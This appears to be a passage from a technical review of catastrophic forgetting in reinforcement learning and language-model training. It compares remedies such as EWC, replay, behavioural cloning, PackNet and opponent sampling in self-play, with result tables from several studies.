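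Sanati and colleagues also test the definition on thought experiments. A learner that never updates does not forget, so this measure also has a floor effect. A memory that holds five bits and overwrites the old ones does forget. Two other verdicts are hard to reconcile. They argue that a two-class model that reverses its predictions at every step doesn't forget, because the reversals are part of how it always behaves. But a trained two-class model forgets if someone swaps its labels, which also reverses every prediction. The first verdict depends on treating the next reversal as something the learner already predicts. But their formal set-up holds fixed everything that affects predictions while the learner simulates its future, and on that reading an odd number of reversals would count as forgetting too.

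As expected, the measure rose sharply at the boundary between two tasks in a small classifier. But it takes a lot of computation. The experiments ran 1,000 copies of the learner through 40 imagined updates each, or 40,000 updates for a single estimate. For a DQN agent, each copy needs its own networks, optimiser and replay buffer. The values also depend on the kind of task, so a propensity of 0.2 in one domain can't be compared with 0.2 in another. For now, the measure is better suited to studying how an algorithm learns than to checking whether a particular agent can still do an old task.

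### The numbers a study should report

Some researchers object to testing old tasks at all, but for anyone who wants to know whether an agent has kept its skills, six scores per task are enough to expose most of the losses described here. For the three-task agent, again supposing that an agent trained on any one task alone reaches 0.80, they are:

| Task | Untrained | Trained alone | Just after training | Best | Lowest since training | Final |
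|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.72, the agent learned all three tasks but could still do only one of them at the end. A reader can also use the table to calculate the final average, backward transfer and the fall from the best score, and to see which task the agent got worse at. The table for a 20-task sequence would have 20 rows.

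A paper that reports forgetting scores needs to include the threshold, the number of test episodes behind each score, the number of training runs and task orders, a confidence interval for each average, and the share of the agent's life that its designers used for tuning. To claim that the agent has lost the underlying knowledge, the paper must also compare the time the agent takes to relearn the task with the time taken by an agent that had the same other training but had never learned that task.

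## How much do agents forget across a sequence of tasks, and what do the remedies cost?

The parking agents forgot severely even though their tasks differed only in the angle of the bays. Nolle and colleagues trained PPO on the four kinds of bay in turn, for 500,000 steps each, and measured a backward transfer of −0.904, which means that its success rate in the three earlier kinds fell by an average of 90.4 percentage points after it had trained on them. Since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, PPO's final success rate in those three kinds averaged less than 10%.

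SAC kept its skill at parking in perpendicular bays until about step 1.25 million. By then, newer transitions had pushed half of its experience of those bays out of the replay buffer, and the rest filled a quarter of it. The timing suggests that the stored experience had been maintaining the skill. The same thing happened when the task order was reversed, but the researchers did not vary the buffer size to test this explanation directly.

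With the order reversed, agents started with parallel parking, the hardest task, and later reached lower success rates in the other bays than agents that trained only on those bays.

Nolle and colleagues also trained agents with the four tasks mixed together, choosing one at random for each episode. After 2 million steps, the same total as before, these agents succeeded in each kind of bay about as often as an agent trained on that kind alone. One network could therefore hold all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order of training.

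### Twenty jobs for a robot arm

Most early remedies for forgetting came from work on image classifiers. In 2021, Wołczyk and colleagues built *Continual World* to compare seven of them in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot arm learns ten jobs, such as hammering, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg, then repeats all ten. Each of the 20 stages lasts a million steps. They chose jobs that an agent could learn in that time, and ordered them so that how much learning one job helped with the next varied widely.

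Every agent used SAC, with separate outputs for each stage. All but one emptied the replay buffer at each switch, so they lacked the temporary protection that the parking agent got from its buffer. The table shows results averaged over 20 runs. The scores just after training are the sum of final success and forgetting.

| Method | How it protects old skills | Just after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
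|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No protection | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 | Penalises changes to all weights equally | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to important weights | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Memory-Aware Synapses | The same, with importance judged by effect on the outputs | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Variational Continual Learning | Keeps a probability distribution over the weights close to the old one | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
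| PackNet | Freezes a share of the weights for each task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | Replays all past experience | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with old samples | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

After plain fine-tuning, the agent's final success rate was 0.05, the score it would get if it could do only the last of the 20 stages. Several remedies almost eliminated forgetting, but most of them also made the agent worse at learning. L2 reduced forgetting to 0.02, but its average score just after training on each stage was 0.45, compared with 0.78 for fine-tuning.

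Wołczyk and colleagues argued from results like these that researchers had focused too much on forgetting. Many standard tests used tasks with little in common, such as unrelated Atari games, so the tests could not show whether old knowledge helped with new tasks. Methods that did well on such tests often worked by restricting changes to the network. In *Continual World*, five of the seven remedies had negative forward transfer, meaning the agent learned more slowly than one starting from scratch. Even the best method reached 0.20, well below the 0.46 the researchers expected from good reuse of old knowledge.

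Forward transfer was lower on the second pass through the ten tasks than on the first for every method, even though an agent should learn a task faster if it has already learned it once. For fine-tuning, it fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

Forgetting can still be harmful, because an agent that loses an old skill can't build on it later. In a set of shorter experiments, agents controlling the arm learned job A, then an interfering job B, then job C, where A was good preparation for C. Even with remedies in place, they learned C more slowly than when they went straight from A to C.

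### Penalties on important weights

EWC holds important weights near their old values by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. During training on task T, the loss becomes

L(θ) = L_T(θ) + Σ_{t<T} Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i^t · (θ_i − θ*_{t,i})²

where L_T is the ordinary loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_{t,i} is its value at the end of an earlier task t. F_i^t, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the policy's choices on task t depend on that weight. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

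The penalty has the same form as the curvature formula for forgetting, with the Fisher information standing in for curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, task A had a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, and task B's gradient was (2, 3). If B's gradient stays constant, the weights move until the penalty balances it:

| Penalty strength λ | Shift in the two weights | Gain on B | Loss on A |
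|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.3) | 4.9 | 2.45 |
| 10 | (0.2, 0.03) | 0.49 | 0.0245 |

Making the penalty ten times stronger cuts the loss on task A to a hundredth of its former size, but also cuts the gain on task B to a tenth.

The original method has to store a set of Fisher values and old weights for every task. An online version keeps only the latest weights and a running total of the Fisher values, updated by

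F_total ← γ · F_total + F_T

so its memory use stays constant. Setting γ below 1 gradually loosens the hold on older tasks.

Nolle and colleagues added the online version to their PPO parking agent and tried five settings. The best setting improved backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764, but the agent's average success rate in the earlier bays was still at most 24%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting and halved forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031.

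EWC did far better in *Continual World*, where the agent lost only 0.02. The task was easier for EWC there because the agent had separate outputs for each stage and the penalty strength was tuned over a whole sequence.

But those advantages may not be the whole explanation. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, also trained SAC on tasks for this simulated arm, but EWC barely helped. On the sequence they designed to be easy, success fell by an average of 0.85 from its earlier best with EWC and by 0.90 without it. A good result for EWC in one study is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, even with the same robot and learning algorithm.

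### Replay and cloning

The Perfect Memory agent in *Continual World* used replay, which seems the most obvious remedy for forgetting because the agent keeps training on old tasks. It kept every transition but finished with a success rate of only 0.12. Its forgetting score was low, at 0.07, mostly because its success rate averaged only 0.19 just after training on each task, so there was little to lose.

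In a 2022 follow-up, Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues, in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared this kind of replay with behavioural cloning. At the end of each task, the agent stores a sample of situations together with the action probabilities that its trained policy gives in each. While it learns later tasks, an extra term in the loss penalises any departure from those stored answers:

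cloning loss = Σ_s KL( π_now(·|s) ‖ π_old(·|s) )

The sum runs over the stored situations s, and KL is the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities.

On the same 20 stages, cloning reached a final success rate of 0.83 and raw replay reached 0.09. Cloning also had a forward transfer of 0.36, higher than the 0.19 for plain fine-tuning in that study. At least on these tasks, then, an agent can protect old skills and still learn new ones quickly.

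The difference probably comes from the critic. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of actions and guides the actor's training. With raw replay, the critic has to estimate values for every old task as well as the new one, and it learns them by bootstrapping, which can spread errors. Cloning gives the actor target actions for the old tasks, so the critic can be trained on the new task alone. When the researchers cloned the critic as well, even a very weak penalty lowered success on a ten-task sequence from 0.82 to 0.77, and stronger penalties lowered it further.

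They also found that some of the slow learning that people might have blamed on EWC's penalty came from ignoring useful old behaviour at the start of each task. SAC normally begins each task with 10,000 steps of random actions. When the agent instead tried out its old policies and explored with the one that earned the most reward, EWC's forward transfer rose from −0.14 to 0.28 and its final success from 0.60 to 0.71.

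Combining this kind of exploration with cloning produced ClonEx-SAC, which reached 0.87 final success and 0.54 forward transfer. The transfer score roughly matches 0.55, the researchers' revised estimate of what good reuse should achieve. The method requires a label for the current task and stored data from old tasks, which may be impossible to keep if the data are private.

Replay also requires memory, especially when there are many tasks. *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows lines on 150 different tracks, and a replay buffer would have to hold examples from all of them. CLEAR, an earlier method that combines replay with cloning, was designed for buffers of 5 million to 450 million video frames.

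Which experience the agent keeps also matters. *ARROW* splits a buffer of about 524,000 observations into two halves. One is an ordinary queue of recent experience, and the other holds a random sample of everything so far. Each chunk of 512 steps gets a random number, and this second half keeps the chunks with the highest numbers. After six equally long tasks, each task fills about a sixth of that half, or about 44,000 observations, no matter how long ago the agent trained on it.

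On six Atari games with little in common, *ARROW* forgot much less than a similar agent whose buffer was a single queue of the same total size. On variants of one game, CoinRun, the benefit was small. The Atari agent also had help that an agent in a changing world would lack, because the researchers rescaled each game's rewards using results from earlier single-game runs.

### A temporary loss even with all the old data

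Even with unlimited replay, an agent may be temporarily unable to do its old tasks after each switch. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested this in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* with two simple balancing problems, including keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. They turned each problem into three tasks with the same physics and rewards. In each task, the agent received a task label and the four numbers describing the state, transformed by a different rotation.

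The agents kept a separate buffer for every task so far, and each update drew equally from all of them. The researchers tested performance every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task, far more often than most studies do, and averaged the results over 50 training runs. With all four algorithms, including DQN and SAC, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one task switch, then recovered partly or fully.

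The drop also appeared when agents kept their buffer and optimiser state between tasks, so resetting them did not explain it. Pusch and colleagues then tested policies with weights on the straight line between those at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For SAC, these policies performed nearly as well on the first task as the two endpoints did, so a path without the drop existed, but training did not follow it. For DQN, performance also dropped along the straight line.

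These problems are very small, and the drops may be shorter or longer in larger ones. Even a temporary drop can matter, because a robot that briefly loses its balance can fall over.

### Separate weights and stored policies

The surest way to keep an old skill is to stop changing the weights that produce it. PackNet does this within a single network by removing the least important connections after each task, briefly retraining the rest and freezing them. While learning the next task, the network can use the frozen weights but change only the free ones.

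In *Continual World*, PackNet forgot nothing and had the highest final success of the original methods, 0.80. It took 15% more time than fine-tuning and needed 50% more parameters. Its larger drawback is that the designer has to specify which task it is facing and, because each task gets a fixed share of the network, has to know roughly how many tasks are coming.

Other methods add new weights for each task. A progressive network adds a new column connected to the internal layers of every earlier one, so its size grows with the square of the number of tasks. CompoNet, introduced in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), adds one module per task and freezes the older ones. The new module receives only the actions that the old policies output, and it can copy one of them, blend several or override them all. Because it doesn't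 connect to their internal layers, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

Malagón and colleagues compared CompoNet with an even simpler method, which fine-tunes one network on every task and saves a complete copy after each. Both agents can return to any old policy, so neither forgets. The table shows the average final success on three sequences.

| Method | 20 robot-arm stages | 10 modes of Space Invaders | 7 modes of Freeway |
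|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, latest network only | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning, all copies saved | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| PackNet | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Saving old copies of the agent prevents most forgetting, provided there is enough storage and the agent can tell which task it is facing. CompoNet's advantage was greatest on Freeway, where it also learned new tasks faster. PackNet scored 0.80 on the robot-arm tasks in *Continual World* but only 0.24 on a newer version of them, so its earlier success also depended on the set-up.

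All the methods in this comparison need a label that marks when a task begins and identifies it. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, replaced the label with a program that identified the task from the agent's observations. In a sequence of four small grid worlds, the program chose the right stored policy almost every time. But only three of five runs kept all four scores above the required 0.6, because the stored policy for the hardest task averaged 0.62. A stored policy cannot benefit from anything the agent learns after saving it.

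### When the same tasks keep coming back

Most of these comparisons go through the tasks once or twice. *Don't Forget the Critic* repeats a cycle of five tasks four times, with 300,000 steps per task and ten runs per method. In one of its three settings, the agent has to reach a staircase in a room, and later tasks add darkness, monsters, traps and finally all of these together. The other two settings are versions of Flappy Bird and a game of catching falling objects.

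Several agents forgot and recovered repeatedly, often with a delay. A plain DQN agent's performance on the first room collapsed in the second cycle, while it was training in that room. The researchers think this happened because the replay buffer was still full of experience from the fifth room when training on the first resumed. Checking for forgetting only during training on other tasks would have missed this collapse.

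One agent had a replay buffer of 1.5 million transitions, enough for a complete cycle, so the buffer always held experience of all five tasks. The agent did well at first but began to forget by the fourth cycle in the rooms and by the second or third in Flappy Bird. This fits the poor results for raw replay in *Continual World*, where the agent also failed to make good use of the data it had.

DQN has no separate actor to clone. It estimates the value Q of each action and takes the action with the highest value. The study therefore stores old value estimates and penalises changes to them:

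value penalty = (λ/N) · Σ (Q_now(s,a) − Q_stored(s,a))²

where N is the number of stored examples in the batch. In the rooms, this method worked well in some runs and failed completely in others. A likely reason is that it stores values only at the end of a task. If the agent has learned the task badly by then, the penalty preserves its mistakes and makes them harder to correct when the task returns.

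An improved version adds examples throughout training, refreshes the stored values for the current task, and applies the penalty from the start instead of waiting for the second task. The following figures are average returns in the five rooms over the whole run, so they reflect both how fast the agents learned and how much they kept:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.60 |
| Original value penalty | 0.64 |
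| Replay of a full cycle | 0.67 |
| PackNet | 0.68 |
| EWC | 0.72 |
| Double DQN | 0.77 |
| Improved value penalty | 0.91 |

Double DQN, a standard correction for DQN's tendency to overestimate values, outperformed EWC, PackNet and full-cycle replay even though it has no special protection against forgetting. Researchers who add a remedy to a weak learning algorithm may therefore be solving a problem that a better algorithm would have reduced on its own.

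The improved penalty was tested on a different kind of agent from the one behind the advice to leave the critic alone, so the two results may not conflict. *Don't Forget the Critic* does not test its method on an actor-critic algorithm such as SAC. Its tasks change only a little from one to the next and always come in the same order, and refreshing the stored values requires task labels.

### Failing to learn the next task

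An agent that forgets nothing can still do badly if earlier training stops it from learning new tasks. Ahn and colleagues found a clear case with the robot arm. Both SAC and PPO could learn from scratch to push an object past a wall. After first learning to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the wall task, even though they were free to change every weight.

A general loss of plasticity, the ability to learn, does not seem to explain the problem, because the same agents went on to learn a third task, closing a window, much better. Four methods meant to restore plasticity also failed to fix it. Ahn and colleagues conclude that learning some tasks leaves the network at a particularly bad starting point for certain others, which they call negative transfer. In 780 further two-task runs, the effect varied widely with the pair of tasks and affected PPO more than SAC.

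The proposed remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two policy networks. The first is reset to random weights before each task, so that it doesn't build on unsuitable old weights, and learns the task by reinforcement learning. The second then learns to imitate the first, rather than learning by trial and error, while also training on stored examples of the policies for earlier tasks.

These results are for SAC on a sequence chosen because negative transfer was severe. Transfer here is the score on a task just after training on it in the sequence, minus the score from training on that task alone.

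| Method | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.500 | 0.504 |
| EWC | −0.457 | 0.512 |
| ClonEx | −0.513 | 0.005 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.041 | 0.008 |

ClonEx and Reset & Distill forgot almost equally little, but ClonEx's success on new tasks was about 51 percentage points lower than if it had learned them from scratch, a shortfall that a forgetting score alone would miss. Comparing PPO with SAC on forgetting alone is also misleading. With plain fine-tuning on this sequence, PPO's forgetting was 0.331 and SAC's was 0.504, but PPO's transfer was −0.624, so it had learned less that it could forget.

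A network that starts again for each task gets no help from earlier ones, so it cannot benefit from the faster learning that ClonEx-SAC achieved in *Continual World*. On a sequence with little negative transfer, Reset & Distill and ClonEx had similar success rates. Resetting is sensible when earlier tasks are likely to hinder learning on later ones, but a designer may not know in advance whether they will.

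### Does a model of the world help?

Some agents, such as DreamerV2, train on experience generated by a world model, a network that predicts the results and rewards of their actions. This looks promising for continual learning because the physics can stay the same when the task changes. For example, a car moves the same way whichever direction the parking bays face.

In the parking study, using a learned world model made no clear difference to forgetting. The third algorithm, Drama, trained a PPO policy inside such a model. It learned individual tasks faster than ordinary PPO, but its success in perpendicular bays fell just as sharply after the first task switch. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the world model may carry over between tasks, while the policy remains specific to each task and is as easy to overwrite as before.

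Nijjer tested this explanation by examining the parts of an agent separately. The agent, based on DreamerV3, learned four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all its past experience for training the world model. Its final scores on the second task, crossing a room with obstacles, were only 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs. Yet the world model still distinguished successful moments in that task from unsuccessful ones as well as it had when the agent first learned the task.

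With the world model frozen, Nijjer then tried to reteach the policy the lost skill using only imagined experience. Reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. In one, the score reached 0.84 and then fell to 0.38, and in another it dropped to zero. Imitation worked in all three, raising the scores to between 0.85 and 0.92. The policy generated many imagined attempts and learned to copy the quarter that the world model scored highest.

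Doing this at intervals during training prevented most of the loss. The average final score on the crossing task rose from 0.37 to 0.82. With four tasks, this took about 15% more computation, and the extra computation grows with the number of tasks. Copying successful episodes from the agent's real past gave 0.68, so most of the improvement came from imitation and a smaller part from imagination. These results come from small grid worlds with three runs per method.

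The world model can also forget when its training data do not cover the old tasks. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm agents on a few simple jobs and then on one that combined them, such as opening a drawer and putting a cube inside. The agents stored a separate policy for each job, but all the policies relied on one world model, so when that model changed, the old policies stopped working properly.

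None of the usual remedies solved this. Keeping 5% of the experience from each old task roughly halved forgetting and gave the fastest learning on the combined task. Agents trained with EWC learned the combined task more slowly than agents starting from scratch. PackNet almost eliminated forgetting, but it froze a quarter of the remaining free weights after each task, so only 42% of the weights were still free after three tasks.

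Averaged over all the methods, the world model DreamerV3 forgot much less than another, TD-MPC2. On tasks that combined familiar movements in a familiar scene, DreamerV3 lost 6 points and TD-MPC2 lost 32, on a scale where 100 is the return of a hand-written expert. When both the movements and the objects varied, they lost 30 and 69. Zhou and colleagues think DreamerV3 forgot less because it learns to reconstruct the whole camera image, including details that the current task does not need.

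The researchers also tested a modular world model that adds three small prediction networks for each job and freezes the older ones. It lost 3.9 points, while a fine-tuned TD-MPC2 lost 35, and the two learned the combined job about equally fast. But both systems used an image-processing network that the researchers had trained in advance on demonstrations of every job and then frozen. Without that pretrained network, the modular model did no better than TD-MPC2.

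## Can an agent forget when its task stays the same?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher switched the agent from one task to the next. But an agent can also forget while it trains on one game, against copies of itself, or on one fixed list of problems, because its own progress changes the data it learns from.

### Interference within one Atari game

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated each Atari game as a single task, as most researchers did. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether learning a later part of a game could damage play in an earlier part. They started with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player works through a series of rooms. Their agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with an added bonus for exploring. It quickly reached a score of 6,600 but had not improved on it after 200 million frames of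 play.

To test whether interference was holding the agent back, the researchers made a copy, called the Memento agent, that started every episode where the original got stuck. The two agents had separate weights, so learning the later rooms could not worsen the original's play in the earlier ones. The copy reliably got past the plateau and scored as much as 14,500. An agent that started from the same point with random weights also got past it.

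Neither training the original agent for longer nor doubling its network's capacity got it past 6,600. The agent had explored far enough, since its replay buffer already held experience from beyond the plateau, but it could not learn from that experience without getting worse at the earlier rooms.

Fedus and colleagues then ran the test on the whole Atari collection, without the exploration bonus. The Memento agent beat the original in 75% of the games, with a median improvement of 25%. Doubling the original's training time gave a median improvement of 3.3%, and doubling its network capacity gave at most 7.4%. With a plain DQN, the Memento agent's median improvement was 17%.

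Some of this improvement may have come from extra practice, because the Memento agent spent all its time beyond the plateau, while the original had to play its way there in every episode. The result also depends on the starting point, since the median improvement fell to 11.9% when the researchers launched the Memento agent from a range of high-scoring positions instead of one.

A second experiment measured interference more directly. The researchers divided four games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time, and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed predictions in earlier ones more than the reverse. These results matched the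 first experiment, in which the Memento agent made progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but not in Pong.

The replay buffer did not prevent the interference, because the mix of experience the agent drew from it kept changing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained at first only on the opening segment, then on several together, then almost entirely on the latest one, and later swung back and forth between them. Rainbow makes these swings worse by sampling transitions with large prediction errors more often. But an agent that samples its buffer evenly can have the same problem, because it spends a lot of time exploring wherever it is stuck, and that experience fills the buffer.

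### An opponent that changes with the agent

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against itself. The rules stay the same, but the opponent changes whenever the agent does. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this method relies on the assumption that a version that beats the latest one will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in games with cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

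Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose version 1 of an agent plays rock 80% of the time and the other two moves 10% each. Version 2 learns to beat it by playing paper 80% of the time, which wins 66% of games and loses 17%. Version 3 favours scissors in the same way and beats version 2 by the same margin. But against version 1, version 3 wins only 17% of games and loses 66%. A chart of each new version's win rate against the previous one would show 66% every time, even though the agent was cycling through the same three strategies.

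An agent that remembers perfectly how to beat rock should still play scissors against an opponent that favours paper, which leaves it open to losing to rock. Preventing interference in the network would not change this, because the agent also needs a reason to guard against its old opponents. Fictitious self-play provides one by training the agent against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

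*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found the expected cycles in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Under plain self-play, almost every saved version of the agent alternated between beating and losing to the versions before and after it.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) addressed the same problem in AlphaStar, an agent for a strategy game in which players build armies without a full view of each other. The paper compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified set-up with one map and one match-up. The Elo rating measures strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

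| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that often lost to an earlier version of itself. This would be barely visible from the ratings alone. The first and last rows differ by 21 Elo points, which gives the higher-rated agent an expected score of about 53% in a direct match, while the same rows differ by 25 percentage points in the last column.

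Playing all past versions equally protected old skills but slowed learning, because the agent wasted many games on opponents it nearly always beat. AlphaStar's remedy was to choose past opponents by how hard they were:

probability of playing B ∝ (1 − w_B)^p

where w_B is the agent's current win rate against B, and a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, an agent that beats three past versions 100%, 80% and 40% of the time would play them in 0%, 10% and 90% of these games. If it starts losing to the first one again, that version returns to the schedule.

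In the full system, the main agents played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against past players chosen this way. The other 15% were against past versions they could no longer beat and against "exploiters", agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that fictitious self-play had not been enough to produce strong agents. In the simplified set-up, adding the exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

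After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. At each stage of training, the researchers calculated which mixture of saved agents would be hardest to exploit. This mixture consisted mostly of recent agents, which suggests little cycling. Training against past opponents was only part of the reason, since AlphaStar also started by imitating human games and received a penalty for straying too far from human play.

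OpenAI used a simpler schedule for its agent for the team game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to avoid a "strategy collapse" in which it could beat only its immediate predecessor.

### Why a fixed set of problems gives a changing signal

Language models can forget even without game levels or opponents. They are often trained on problems drawn at random from a fixed collection, with a program checking their answers. Shen and colleagues call the forgetting that can follow "endogenous" because it comes from the training process itself, not from a change of task.

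The cause is the training method described earlier, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns only if their rewards differ. If it solves a problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that the model learns from it |
|---|---|
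| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Training samples every problem equally often throughout, but the problems the model learns from change as it improves. Hard problems start to affect its training, and problems it has mastered stop affecting it.

The answers in the training data change too. The model trains on its own current attempts, so when it stops using a method, that method disappears from the data. This second change also affects algorithms such as PPO, which compare an attempt's reward with a learned value estimate and can therefore learn even when every attempt gets the same reward.

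A model may slowly get worse at a problem it has mastered until it starts making mistakes, then learn from them and recover, so its success rate swings up and down. Its success rate may also fall so far that recovery becomes unlikely. At a 0.1% success rate, a group of eight attempts will contain a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

### The same answers in two orders

To isolate the effect of this shifting data, Shen and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier, with the same recorded answers in original or shuffled order. It used supervised training, with no live attempts or rewards. The clearest difference was for Llama 3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on short programming problems:

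| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Attained gain | 41.8 | 37.5 |
| Unrecovered loss | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Final success | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Problems that improved with no detected decline | 30.7% | 46.6% |

The copy trained in the original order had the higher attained gain but lost almost three times as much as the other copy, so it finished 3.8 points behind. The original order finished ahead in two cases, by 3.1 points on logic puzzles and by 1.2 points on programming with another model.

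The researchers also checked how well the two Llama copies could still reproduce the answers they had trained on. Both reproduced the current batch about equally well. The shuffled copy did better on earlier answers, while the other copy's error on them stopped falling and began to rise slowly.

One possible cause is that the recorded data left out problems the model had mastered, just as live training would ignore them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with those answers included, Llama's unrecovered loss on programming was 12.5 in the original order and 4.1 when shuffled, both almost the same as before. So a lack of practice on mastered problems cannot be the whole explanation.

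Live training can't shuffle answers, because the model hasn't produced the later ones yet, but it can replay earlier ones. Keeping the original order and adding a batch of earlier answers at every step reduced unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. For Llama on programming, the reduction was 2.0 points, about a quarter of the reduction from shuffling. Final success rose in three combinations and fell in the other three.

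### Pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

The success rates above are all pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The two measures can move in opposite directions when averaged over many problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 32.5% and its average pass@64 is about 98%, because 64 attempts are nearly always enough to solve either problem. If training raises the first success rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% while average pass@64 falls to 50%.

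Shen and colleagues found this pattern when they moved from recorded answers to live reinforcement learning. They trained each model with and without replay for the same number of steps, then tested it on problems outside the training set.

| Subject and model | Pass@1 at start | Pass@1, standard | Pass@1, replay | Pass@64 at start | Pass@64, standard | Pass@64, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
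| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2-3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
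| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2-3B | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |

In all six mathematics and programming runs, standard training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@64 by 5.8 to 17.5 points. Average reward, which follows pass@1, would not have shown this loss.

Replay prevented most of the fall in pass@64, though the score still ended slightly below its starting level in all six runs. Replay also reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight rows, with the largest reduction for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, from 17.5 to 4.5 points. That model's attained gain was lower with replay (22.1 points) than without it (28.2 points), but it kept much more of the gain and finished 6.9 points higher on pass@1 than it did without replay.

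To check whether lucky scores had inflated these losses, the researchers randomly split each checkpoint's answers into two halves. They used one half to choose the best checkpoint for each problem and the other to score it, so the same lucky answers could not affect both steps. This method tends to underestimate forgetting, but the researchers still found a growing loss on problems from the mathematics training set, though only a small one on the programming training set.

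### How replaying past successes helps

In these live runs, the model kept learning from its new attempts while it also practised reproducing correct answers from earlier in training:

total objective = reinforcement-learning objective + λ · average log-probability of stored correct answers

with λ set to 0.1. The program picked stored problems more often if the model had recently done badly on them. After replaying a problem, it set that problem's priority to zero and let it recover gradually over one pass through the training data, so that a few hard problems would not take over.

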